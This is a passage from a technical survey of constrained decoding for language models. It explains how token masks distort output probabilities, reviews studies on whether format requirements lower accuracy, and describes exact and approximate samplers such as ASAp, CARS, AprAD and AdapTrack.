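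A mask also does not ensure that the output will be finished. Willard and Louf's sampling loop stops after a set number of tokens, even if the text is incomplete. Dang and colleagues give the example of a tool call in which the model keeps opening new braces. Every token is valid, but the call is useless if it reaches the limit before the braces close. In their tests, ordinary masks produced valid JSON calls about 95% of the time, while masks that accounted for the number of tokens remaining did so every time.

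## How masking was found to distort the model, 2024 to 2026

Engines such as Outlines and XGrammar made masking fast, but masking can still give valid outputs the wrong probabilities. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed how large this error can be in a language model. Pachet and colleagues had corrected the same error for Markov chains in 2011. Also in 2024, a separate dispute began over whether requiring a format makes a model's answers worse. The two questions overlap less than they seem to, because a sampler that gives every valid output the right probability can still produce a wrong answer.

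### The exact rule for the next token

Let s be the text so far, p(s) its probability under the base model, and v(s) its future validity, the chance that the model will complete it validly. The base model writes s and then finishes validly with probability p(s) · v(s). It writes s, then the token a, and then finishes validly with probability p(s) · p(a | s) · v(sa). Dividing one by the other gives the probability of a as the next token under g, the exact conditional distribution:

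g(a | s) = p(a | s) · v(sa) / v(s).

This is the rule behind the backward pass, except that it uses the whole text so far instead of the previous note. Park and colleagues call v the "expected future grammaticality" because their rules are grammars. The backward pass is impractical for neural networks, so a program can only estimate v.

A mask checks only whether a valid completion exists. In effect, it replaces v(sa) with 1 wherever v(sa) is above zero, then rescales. A token that leads to a valid ending once in a billion tries therefore gets the same weight as one that always does. The mask matches g at a given step only if v(sa) is the same for every allowed token.

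### A string that should end in 1

Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to generate a binary string that ends with a 1, which it did about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that permits only 17 strings: 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that begin with 1. Eight of the 17 end in 1, so a faithful sampler would nearly always return one of those eight. When a mask enforced the grammar, only 30% of the strings ended in 1.

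In the paper's diagram of the model's probabilities, 0 and 1 each have probability 0.45 as the first digit. Both can lead to a permitted string, so the mask allows both, and half of the outputs start with 0. After a first 0, the grammar permits only four more zeros and then the end marker. The model gives the end marker a probability of about 10⁻⁸ after 00000, because stopping there would disobey the prompt, but the mask removes every alternative and so raises that probability to 1.

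The diagram covers only some of the possible strings, so we need a few assumptions to finish the calculation. We assume that after an opening 1, each further digit has probability 0.3, and that the end marker has probability 0.3 after a final 1 and 10⁻⁸ after a final 0. An opening 0 has a future validity of 0.45⁴ · 10⁻⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. An opening 1 has a future validity of about 8 · 0.3⁴ · 0.3, or 0.019. The mask therefore opens with 0 half the time, whereas exact sampling would do so about twice in a hundred million strings.

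The fifth digit causes a smaller loss of the same kind. The mask allows 0 and 1 equally there, although the model would almost never stop after a 0. As a result, half of the strings that start with 1 end in 0, and only 25% of all strings end in 1, close to the 30% that Park and colleagues measured.

| | Probability under the base model | Product of feasible masses | With a mask | Exact conditional distribution |
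|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 50% | 0.000002% |
| Each string from 1 to 1, such as 11111 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.5 × 10⁻² | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| Each string from 1 to 0, such as 11110 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.1% | 0.0000004% |

### Feasible mass and the projection tax

The masked probabilities in the table follow from the formula for redrawing notes, p(x) / (F₁ · F₂ · … · Fₙ), where Fₜ is the feasible mass at step t. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity for masked language models. As with redrawn notes, low feasible mass along the way makes an output too common. For 00000, the factor of 10⁻⁸ appears in both p(x) and the divisor and cancels out, so the model's strongest evidence against the string has no effect on how often it appears.

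Reddy and colleagues also use feasible mass to measure how far a mask moves the model. At a single step, the mask gives the closest distribution over the allowed tokens, at a KL divergence of −log F, just as g is the closest over whole outputs, at −log Z. Over whole outputs the steps add up:

KL(m‖p) = average of (−log F₁ − log F₂ − … − log Fₙ),

where m is the distribution of masked outputs and the average is over outputs drawn from m. Reddy and colleagues call this sum the projection tax. A step at which half the probability is on allowed tokens adds one bit, and a step with 1% adds 6.6 bits.

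For the binary strings, Z is about 0.0087, so any sampler that obeys the rule must diverge from the original model by at least 6.8 bits. Masking diverges by 24.3 bits. It chooses the closest allowed distribution at each step, but this does not produce the closest distribution over whole strings. The extra 17.5 bits are its divergence from g, which an exact sampler would avoid.

The tax can therefore be high without any distortion among the valid outputs. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply in the form `{"answer": "..."}`. The model is more likely to begin with ordinary prose, so the feasible mass is low at the opening brace and the field name. But every valid reply starts with those same characters, so masking divides the probability of every valid reply by the same number at these steps and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

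The masked model output 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14. Rejection sampling would have produced the same opening far more slowly and left the model just as little room to work out x. The format itself probably lowered the quality of the valid outputs, and a more faithful sampler would reproduce that loss.

### Faithful samples and correct programs

Park and colleagues tested how much the distortion matters in practice by drawing 2,000 samples per task from Mistral-7B. The tasks included writing 15 string-handling programs and 15 bit-arithmetic expressions. They compared a mask with their own sampler, ASAp, which uses earlier samples to correct its estimates of how likely a partial output is to end up valid.

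ASAp and masking solved almost the same set of problems, and Park and colleagues concluded that ASAp had no strong effect on solving tasks. On one problem about combining names, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and masking 12 times. On another, about extracting initials, ASAp succeeded 69 times and masking 363 times, because the mask's bias happened to favour the most likely program. For string problems both methods could solve, ASAp was correct 73% less often on average, while on bit arithmetic it was correct 38% more often. Being closer to g helps only if the model itself favours good answers among the valid ones, and ASAp had not fully converged on many of the problems.

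### Answers in free text and in JSON

Most users of masks want one correct answer, not a representative sample. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether format requirements make such answers worse. Their reasoning tasks were GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), Last Letter (joining the last letters of several names) and Shuffled Objects (giving the final arrangement after a series of swaps). They also used four classification tasks, including DDXPlus, in which the model chooses among 49 diagnoses.

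They compared free text with prompts that asked for JSON, and with JSON mode, a setting model providers offer for producing valid JSON. The requested JSON had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. They used another model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answers so that small formatting slips would not be penalised.

| | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
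| GSM8K: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GSM8K: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| GSM8K: Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Last Letter: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Last Letter: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Last Letter: Llama 3 8B | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| DDXPlus: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1% | 55.5% | 51.9% |
| DDXPlus: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |
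| DDXPlus: Llama 3 8B | 12.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |

When the prompt asked for JSON, Llama's accuracy on the Last Letter task fell by 42 points, but only 0.15% of its outputs failed to parse, so broken JSON does not explain the losses. JSON raised accuracy on the diagnosis task, and Tam and colleagues attributed the gain to the narrower choice of answers.

GPT-3.5 collapsed on Last Letter in JSON mode because every response put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model generated its answer before any reasoning. With OpenAI's newer schema-constrained output, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on all three reasoning tasks was within three points of its accuracy in free text.

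In November 2024, .txt, the company behind Outlines, published Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that JSON mode is a trained behaviour that guarantees nothing, so it does not test masking. He also found that the prompts were unequal. One recorded prompt for Llama 3 8B in JSON mode told the model to use "the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields, so it gave no indication of the expected format.

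Kurt reran the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with prompts that showed the required format, and with up to 250 characters for reasoning before the answer. On Last Letter, the mask raised the score from 65% to 68% with a prompt for plain text, and from 73% to 77% with a prompt for JSON. Comparing the masked text prompt (68%) with the unmasked JSON prompt (73%) would have made the mask look harmful, because the JSON prompt scored higher with or without it.

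Scores also depended on the method used to extract answers from the text. The free-text answers that Tam and colleagues recorded for one Last Letter prompt scored 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. Kurt works for a company that promotes masking, and his four-point gain on Last Letter is six questions out of 150, too few to establish an improvement. But his results do not fit the large losses that Tam and colleagues reported for the same model.

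### Room to reason

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) argued in *CRANE* that the real limit is how much the model may write before it answers. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so if the rule allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to finish the whole calculation in one pass. They proved that a model restricted to a finite set of answers can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve.

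Deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, for example, is probably beyond that limit. A model under the restriction could solve this problem only if two complexity classes were equal, which most theorists doubt. The same kind of model can solve it if it is free to write down intermediate steps. The proof covers only rules that permit finitely many outputs, so it does not apply to JSON with an open-ended reasoning field.

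Their program, CRANE, turns the mask on and off while the model writes. The prompt asks the model to put formulas between `<<` and `>>`. The model reasons in free text until it writes `<<`, and the mask then enforces the grammar until the model writes `>>`.

Nine models were tested on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems whose answers are formulas. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, adding a mask changed accuracy by −1 to +5 points, so the mask did little harm. CRANE scored 3 to 18 points higher than a mask applied from the start. It also beat free reasoning without a mask by 2 to 10 points, partly because some unmasked formulas had syntax errors.

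Their test on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, supports the same explanation. The grammar used there already left space for reasoning in comments, and masking from the start did better than free text for all three models, by margins that ranged from slight to clear. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 32% in free text, 39% with the mask and 46% with CRANE. Only 57% of its free-text translations into logic compiled. In both experiments the program always took the most probable token, so the results measure the quality of single answers and not the distribution of samples.

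*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses the feasible-mass identity to defend masks. If the correct answer x passes the rule, and the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, the mask divides its probability p(x) by the product of the feasible masses. That product is at most 1, so the mask cannot make the correct answer less likely.

The argument is sound and applies to every valid output, good or bad, but the binary strings show its limits. By the calculation above, the mask raises the probability of 11111 from 0.1% to 3.1%, yet the share of strings ending in 1 drops from 90% to 30%. Nearly all of the model's good strings had the wrong length, so they were already failures by the theorem's standard. That standard is right for software that cannot use an invalid output, but it does not apply when a person or another model could have understood the answer anyway.

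Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that masks matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format were the same. The largest and most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules about content, such as requiring exactly four letters on the Last Letter task. Such rules give the sampler information about the answer as well as the format. They accept that constraining the reasoning itself can help or hurt. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

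### Writing a draft first

CRANE does not help if the output must follow the format from its first character, as a tool call must. For such cases, Reddy and colleagues call the model twice, a method they name draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first answers in free text. The program then adds this draft to the prompt and calls the model again with a mask.

The draft raises the feasible mass because the model is more likely to produce the formatted version when a solution is already in its context. On MATH-500, 500 competition problems, feasible mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.79 to 0.87 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across sampled drafts, the correlation between feasible mass and correct outputs was 0.71.

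Drafting also improved accuracy at every size. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems that each model solved.

| Parameters | Free text | JSON requested, no mask | JSON requested, with mask | Draft first, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
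| 8 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Extra text accounts for only part of the gain from drafting. When both methods had a total of 900 tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 6.4% with a mask alone and 15.8% with a draft. The second call seldom corrects a wrong draft. In four models, at most 3.3% of wrong drafts led to a correct final answer, compared with 73% to 84% of correct drafts. A draft therefore both raises the feasible mass and supplies the solution, and the experiments do not fully separate the two effects.

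The second call took little extra time. With batched requests, the 7-billion-parameter model needed 1.8 minutes for all of MATH-500, compared with 1.6 for a mask alone. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) uses one call, in which the model reasons freely until a trigger token switches the mask on. This added only 5 to 20 tokens, and every output had a valid format.

### The prompt, the mask and the model

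In Reddy and colleagues' table, asking for JSON lowers scores by at most about five points, and the mask lowers them by a further 9 to 28. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found nearly the opposite in *The Format Tax*. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by only another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 already showed it without the mask.

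Scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues noticed that automatic matching missed correct MATH-500 answers written in different markup, which exaggerated the loss, so they had a language model judge whether answers were equivalent. In Reddy and colleagues' comparison, format errors do not count against the unmasked scores, but their main results count an answer only if it is both correct and valid. By that standard, which matters for software that needs valid JSON, the 14-billion-parameter model did no worse with a mask (47.6%) than when the prompt alone asked for JSON (47.0%).

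Lee and colleagues traced the accuracy loss caused by the prompt to shorter reasoning. Of about 110,000 structured outputs, 71% were shorter than the free-text answer to the same question, and answers went from correct to wrong most often when the length changed most. Answering freely and reformatting in a second call raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average, significantly improving 42 of 72 combinations and worsening two. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad first raised accuracy by 9.2 points but worsened 11 combinations, mostly on logic puzzles.

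The evidence is mixed on whether small models lose the most accuracy when they must keep to a format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that keeping to a schema can use up a substantial part of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and warns that its answers can be valid in form but wrong. Reddy and colleagues' figures support this in relative terms. With a mask, their 1-billion-parameter model lost about three quarters of its free-text accuracy and their 14-billion-parameter model just over a third, but the larger model lost more in percentage points. Lee and colleagues' open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, showed no clear trend with size. Without a mask, the smallest lost 3.4 points on average and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 5.8.

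Training seems to matter at least as much. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, two commercial models from 2025, did slightly better with masked JSON than with free text. GPT-5.4 nano also handled JSON well, but its score on MATH-500 fell by 59 points when a mask enforced XML, and by less than three when the prompt only asked for XML. Under the mask, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model to write structured output mainly in JSON.

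## Making exact rejection cheaper, 2024 to 2026

Ordinary rejection sampling makes no use of the samples it rejects. If a model tends to start with "The solution is" when the rule requires a program, the sampler will keep generating and discarding that opening. Several recent samplers record what broke the rule and use that record to avoid repeating it. Some of them still sample exactly from g, while others allow a small error to save computation.

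### ASAp

ASAp, Park and colleagues' sampler, starts as a mask and improves with use. For each partial output s, it keeps an estimate u(s) of the future validity v(s). The estimate starts at 1 if s has any valid completion and 0 if it has none, which is what a mask assumes. The program draws the next token a with probability proportional to p(a | s) · u(sa). After finishing an output, it works back from the last token to the first and updates each estimate on the path:

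u(s) = Σ_a p(a | s) · u(sa).

Forbidden tokens add nothing to this sum, so any probability the model gave them lowers the estimates for every earlier point on the path.

Suppose the first sample in the binary-string example is 00000. The only token allowed after it is the end marker, which has a probability of 10⁻⁸, so u(00000) falls from 1 to 10⁻⁸. The estimate for 0000 then falls to 0.45 · 10⁻⁸, and the updates continue back to the opening 0, whose estimate falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is its exact future validity, because no other permitted string starts with 0. Later samples will almost never start with 0, although the first had an even chance of doing so.

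The program takes longer to learn the strings that start with 1. Suppose the next sample is 11111, with the same assumed probabilities as in the previous section. The estimate for an opening 1 falls from 1 to 0.43, which is still well above the true value of 0.019 because the program has not yet explored partial strings such as 10 and 110, and their estimates are still 1.

An update can temporarily make good strings rarer. After 1111, a mask chooses 0 and 1 equally often. Once ASAp has sampled 11111, it has the correct estimate of 0.3 for that string, but its estimate for the untried 11110 is still 1. It therefore chooses 0 after 1111 about 77% of the time, although the model would almost never end a string at 11110.

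Park and colleagues proved that u(s) is never below v(s) and converges to it as the number of samples grows. But ASAp outputs every sample it draws along the way, and the first comes from the same distribution as a sample drawn with a mask. An application that needs only one output per prompt therefore gains nothing. The divergence from g was close to zero within 75 samples on the binary strings, but it had barely improved after 2,000 on some of the program-writing tasks.

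### CARS

Parys and colleagues attribute ASAp's bias to masking every sample. Their method, Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling (CARS), keeps a similar record but lets the model draw any token that the record has not yet ruled out. If the output breaks the rule, the program discards it.

The record is a tree in which each branch is a token. Whenever an attempt passes through a new partial output s, the program asks the grammar which tokens may not follow it and rules out those branches. Here u(s) is the probability that the base model, continuing from s, will avoid every branch ruled out so far. It starts at 1 everywhere. Ruling out token a after s lowers u(s) by p(a | s). The program then subtracts the lost probability from each earlier point in the tree, after multiplying it by the probability of the tokens in between. On the next attempt, it draws a after s with probability

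p(a | s) · u(sa) / u(s).

When we multiply these probabilities along a complete output x, the intermediate values of u cancel, as they did in the backward pass for Markov chains, so x appears with probability p(x)/U, where U is the value of u at the start of the text. Since U is the same for every output, the valid outputs keep their relative probabilities, and discarding the invalid ones gives samples from exactly g. This is true on the first attempt, when U = 1 and CARS is plain rejection sampling, and after any number of updates. An attempt passes with probability Z/U, which rises as U falls towards Z.

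Parys and colleagues illustrate the savings with a grammar for sums of zeros and ones, such as `1+0+1`. Suppose the model writes `0++`, which is invalid. An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, rules out only that string, which has a probability of 0.45³, or about 0.09. CARS removes the following:

- all forbidden first tokens, with a total probability of 0.3
- all forbidden tokens after `0`, with 0.45 · 0.55, or about 0.25
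- all forbidden tokens after `0+`, with 0.45³, or about 0.09

The total is about 0.64, though the paper gives it as 0.63. With U down to 0.36, the next attempt is 2.8 times as likely to pass as the first, compared with only 1.1 times after the older method's update. CARS also learns from valid outputs, because each one shows which tokens are forbidden at each point along its path.

The difference is larger with real vocabularies. On one program-writing task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model assigned 28% probability to starting with `(set` and 8% to `(check`, neither of which can begin a valid answer. A single query to the grammar ruled out 128,255 of the 128,256 possible first tokens, whereas adaptive rejection sampling would have had to fail once for each token it ruled out.

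In some tests of writing input files for software, adaptive rejection sampling still rejected over 99% of attempts after 1,000 samples, while CARS lowered the rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples. The table shows how many attempts the Llama model needed for 100 valid outputs. "First token only" is a simplified form of CARS that rules out only forbidden first tokens.

| | Plain rejection | Adaptive rejection | First token only | CARS |
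|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 206 | 139 | 186 | 111 |
| Molecules: isocyanates | 139 | 132 | 154 | 132 |
| Molecules: acrylates | about 2,100 | 871 | about 2,100 | 277 |
| JSON test files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 601 | 130 |
| XML test files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 893 | 440 |
| SQL test scripts | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 1,960 | 1,004 |

The table counts whole generations, though Parys and colleagues sometimes call them forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the network and produces one token. CARS needed between 1.1 and 10 generations per valid output, while a mask always needs one. CARS helps most where the grammar allows few tokens and the model often picks others. It could save little for isocyanates because about 70% of plain samples already passed.

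When the prompt for the SQL test scripts included the grammar, the first-token version produced 100 valid files in about 1,560 attempts, but CARS had not reached 100 after 2,000. This is hard to explain, because CARS also rules out every forbidden first token and so should have needed fewer attempts.

Exact sampling also improved the answers on a standard set of database questions. With a mask, 52.5% of the Llama model's queries returned the right result. With CARS, 57.8% did, and it needed only 11% more generations. The other exact methods scored between 57.3% and 57.6%, as expected if they all sample from the same distribution. ASAp had shown no consistent benefit, but its output distribution was often still far from g.

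Maintaining the tree took about 4% of the time across all the benchmarks, compared with 76% for running the model and 18% for checking the rules. Memory can be a bigger problem. The median run needed 431 megabytes for the tree, but a task on planning satellite observations needed 285 gigabytes. Parys and colleagues proved that the expected amount of probability removed per attempt never increases, so a program can stop adding to the tree after a while without losing much. Sampling remains exact after it stops, because the argument above holds for any value of U. On the satellite task, stopping after 100 samples would have limited the tree to about 2.5 gigabytes and kept at least 70% of the improvement in the acceptance rate.

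CARS learns little when outputs can break a rule in many unrelated ways. If a rule requires a particular token in twentieth place, the program finds an error only after 19 unrestricted tokens, and the next attempt will almost certainly take a different path. Kim and colleagues' rule that a 30-token text contain "amazing" is similar, since nearly every text can still satisfy it until just before the end. CARS also performs poorly when the model rarely writes what the rule requires. Parys and colleagues tried requiring a particular timeout setting in every SQL test script, without showing the model an example. In 2,000 attempts, plain rejection sampling produced no valid scripts, and CARS accepted fewer than one attempt in a thousand.

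### Testing only the tokens drawn

CARS and ASAp need a quick way to find all the forbidden tokens at a given point. A grammar engine can provide one, but some rules exist only as a program that accepts or rejects a text. Running such a program on each of 100,000 possible tokens would be very slow. Lipkin and colleagues therefore apply adaptive rejection sampling to one token at a time. Their method draws a token, tests it, and, if it fails, excludes it before drawing again.

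Removing a forbidden token once it is drawn does not change the proportions among the others, so the accepted token has the same distribution as with a mask. TheAI program draws a forbidden token x before any allowed one with probability p(x) / (p(x) + F), where F is the total probability of the allowed tokens. The sum of these probabilities over all forbidden tokens is the expected number of rejections. Suppose one forbidden token has a probability of 0.999 and the allowed tokens share the remaining 0.001. Ordinary redrawing would take 1,000 draws on average, but removing the forbidden token after its first draw limits the total to two.

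Finished outputs are biased in the same way as masked ones. Masking divides p(x) by the product of the output's feasible masses, F₁ · F₂ · … · Fₙ, so weighting each output by that product would correct the bias. Masking already adds up the allowed probabilities, which gives F without extra computation, but a program that tests only a few tokens has to estimate it.

Lipkin and colleagues' method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling, does this by continuing to draw until it finds a second allowed token, which may be the same as the first. The estimate is

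(1 − ψ) / (n + 1),

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the number rejected in both rounds. The output uses only the first allowed token.

In the earlier example of a reply about a shop's stock, `true` and `false` were allowed and had a total probability of 0.6. If the program draws the forbidden quotation mark, which has a probability of 0.3, and then `true` twice, the estimate is (1 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.35. If it draws `true` and then `false`, the estimate is 1. Individual estimates are rough, but their average over all possible draws is exactly 0.6. Multiplying the estimates from every step gives a weight for the whole output that is also correct on average.

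A weight is useful only for comparing several candidates, as particle methods do when they drop partial outputs with low weights and copy those with high ones. The bias remains with a single candidate, and although the results approach g as the number of candidates grows, they are not exact for any fixed number.

Running a full mask was practical on only one of Lipkin and colleagues' five tasks, writing strings that match complex patterns. Masking took 6.91 seconds per string, compared with 0.13 for their adaptive redrawing method without weights. In most steps, the method needed to test only two or three tokens. It is faster with models that already tend to follow the rule, because fewer draws fail.

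The table gives scores on all five tasks, with seconds per example in brackets. The score is the percentage of correct outputs, except for molecules, where it measures resemblance to known drugs.

| | No rule | Redrawing, no weights | Ten complete samples, failures discarded | Redrawing with weights, five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0 (0.8) | 56.9 (1.1) | 60.0 (2.8) | 60.8 (5.3) |
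| JSON | 68.3 (2.4) | 78.1 (3.8) | 84.5 (6.2) | 90.3 (10.5) |
| Planning goals | 3.2 (1.1) | 18.0 (0.8) | 20.5 (4.6) | 52.8 (2.6) |
| Molecules | 0.15 (0.5) | 0.57 (0.6) | 0.54 (2.0) | 0.57 (1.5) |
| Patterns | 57.0 (0.10) | 99.3 (0.13) | 78.1 (0.28) | 99.0 (0.36) |

Weights helped on the first three tasks, where the test on an unfinished output can miss problems that appear only later. For molecules and patterns, the test detects every dead end, and weights did not change the scores. Some of the gain comes from more valid outputs rather than more faithful sampling. The JSON score, for example, counts only whether the output fits its schema. For database queries, discarding failures from ten plain samples did about as well as the weighted method in half the time.

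The method can also be too computationally demanding for complicated grammars. Parys and colleagues tried it with ten candidates on their software-testing tasks and could not complete a single generation on their hardware.

### Going back part of the way

CARS starts over after each failure, which wastes a lot of computation if the error comes late in a long text. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method, AprAD, that goes back only part of the way. It uses a test from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model's probabilities determine how many to keep.

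When the text breaks the rule, AprAD removes it from the model's distribution, as adaptive rejection sampling would. It then treats the text as a draft and checks it from the first token. If the removal has lowered a token's probability, AprAD keeps the token with probability equal to the new value divided by the old one; otherwise it always keeps the token. When it first rejects a token, it draws a replacement from those whose probability has risen and continues from there. Removing one long sequence barely affects the probabilities of the opening tokens, so AprAD usually keeps most of the text.

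In Melcer and colleagues' simplest example, a model writes two letters, each equally likely to be A or B, and AA is forbidden. A mask turns every AA into AB. AprAD first rechecks the opening A, whose probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 once AA is excluded. It therefore keeps that A two thirds of the time and otherwise changes it to B.

| | Mask | AprAD | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 50% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
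| BA | 25% | 29.2% | 33.3% |
| BB | 25% | 29.2% | 33.3% |

AprAD removes half of the mask's error in this example. It is not exact because it revises earlier tokens only after sampling a token that breaks the rule. A quarter of runs produce AB without ever sampling AA, so they keep an opening A that should have become less common.

Melcer and colleagues compared AprAD against masking and against a method that restarts after every error. They call the restarting method ASAp, but unlike Park and colleagues' version, it samples without a mask and discards failures, which makes it exact. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had to write up to 200 tokens without using a given vowel. The team limited each text to 2,000 runs of the model, and four AI researchers rated the results without knowing which method had produced them.

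| | Quality, out of 5 | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.68 | 1.0 |
| Mask | 3.56 | 1.0 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 4.2 |
| Restart | 1.72 | 321 |

The restarting method often ran out of attempts after a few words. With the mask, the model kept going by misspelling words, such as "unches" for "inches" in instructions for tying a tie that could not contain the letter I. AprAD usually went back far enough to choose different words.

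Restarting is more practical when errors are rare. One test used a checker that looked for nonexistent names in Python programs. On the tasks where the methods gave different results, a 15-billion-parameter model solved 22.1% with a mask, 25.9% with AprAD and 26.1% with restarts. Compared with generating without a rule, restarting took 56% more model runs and AprAD took 8% more.

*AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues, 2025) reconsiders earlier tokens at every step instead of waiting for an error. In the paper's example, a programmer needs a function for the rank of a matrix in a recent version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gives 57% of its probability to the old name, `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists, and 19% to the current one, `linalg.matrix_rank`. A mask allows the opening `matrix` because other valid names start with it. After `matrix_`, the model gives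 99.6% of its probability to `rank`, which the mask forbids. With the mask, the model produces `matrix_power`, an unrelated function, 58% of the time, although it originally gave that name a probability of only 0.2%.

At each new point, AdapTrack finds the forbidden next tokens and lowers its estimates of future validity for the whole path. In the example, it discovers the problem without having to draw `rank`, and the probability of opening with `matrix` drops from 60% to 0.55%. It therefore keeps that opening with probability 0.0055/0.60, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and draws a different first token.

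In the example where AA is forbidden, AdapTrack gives all three valid outputs the correct probability of one third. However, the proof that its proportions are correct covers only the sequences it has explored. Its proportions are wrong under a rule from Dang and colleagues, which requires three-digit binary strings to contain exactly one 1. The model gives both digits equal probability at every step, so 001, 010 and 100 should each appear a third of the time. A mask produces 100 half the time. Working through AdapTrack's procedure gives 100 a probability of 5/18, or 28%, which is a smaller error in the opposite direction. The error arises because AdapTrack can finish 001 before it has examined what may follow 01, so its estimate for an opening 0 is still too high when it stops.

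AdapTrack's gains were largest on renamed functions. Li and colleagues tested it on 419 functions whose names became longer in the second version of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. With a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model, the share of correct names was 21% with a mask and 61% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files that used such functions, the gain was 11 to 14 percentage points for the four models tested. On two general programming benchmarks, the gain was at most five points.

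They also repeated Park and colleagues' test of faithfulness, drawing 2,000 samples for most problems. The average KL divergence from the base model was 11.5 with a mask, 11.9 with ASAp and 10.0 with AdapTrack. Each figure includes the unavoidable distance from the base model to g, so only the differences between methods are informative.

AdapTrack ran the model about 20% more often than masking did when the old names were valid, and about 60% more often when only the new names were. Limiting backtracking to eight tokens kept most of the improvement on both sets of TensorFlow functions, but the proof does not apply with such a limit.

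## Samplers that estimate the future, 2023 to 2026

CARS and AdapTrack estimate future validity from the forbidden tokens they encounter. Calculating it directly, as the backward pass does for Markov chains, would remove the need to discard anything. But Pachet and Roy proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient general method can do this for models whose next token can depend on all previous tokens.

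Their proof starts from #SAT, the problem of counting how many settings of m true-or-false variables satisfy a logical formula. This is #P-hard, like counting the valid sequences in Rivaud and colleagues' proof. Pachet and Roy build a model around the formula. It first writes m random digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, which stand for the settings. If they satisfy the formula, the next token is the end marker. If not, the model writes an extra symbol first. The rule is only that the text must be exactly m + 1 tokens long, including the end marker. Each string of digits has probability 1/2ᵐ, so

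Z = (number of settings that satisfy the formula) / 2ᵐ.

For the formula "a or b", three of the four true/false settings satisfy it, so Z is 3/4. An exact method for computing Z for every model of this kind could solve #SAT. Each next-token probability is easy to compute and a finite automaton can check the rule, so the difficulty comes from combining the two. The hardness result also covers writing lines with an exact number of syllables and filling gaps before a fixed ending, because "length L, then stop" is a special case of both.

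Like Kim and colleagues' theorem, this one concerns the worst case, so good samplers may still exist for ordinary tasks. The proof uses a model built around a hard formula and requires an exact value of Z, but a sampler may need neither. For the formula "a or b", rejection sampling accepts three samples in four without computing Z. An estimate of Z can also be good enough, since 1,000 unfiltered samples will usually measure an acceptance rate of 40% to within three percentage points. The theorem does rule out a fast exact calculation that works for every model, so researchers have to test each approximation on the tasks they care about.

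### Weighted partial outputs

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. At each step, the program samples a token for every particle under the mask and multiplies the particle's weight by the feasible mass at that step. As in Lipkin and colleagues' method, these weights correct the mask's bias. The program then resamples by drawing a new set of particles from the old one with probabilities proportional to their weights, so particles with low weights tend to disappear and those with high weights are often copied.

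In the previous section's example, all three-digit binary strings are equally likely, and the output must contain exactly one 1. A mask produces 100 half the time instead of the correct third of the time. If three particles draw 0, 1 and 1 as their first digits, their weights are all still 1 because both digits are allowed.

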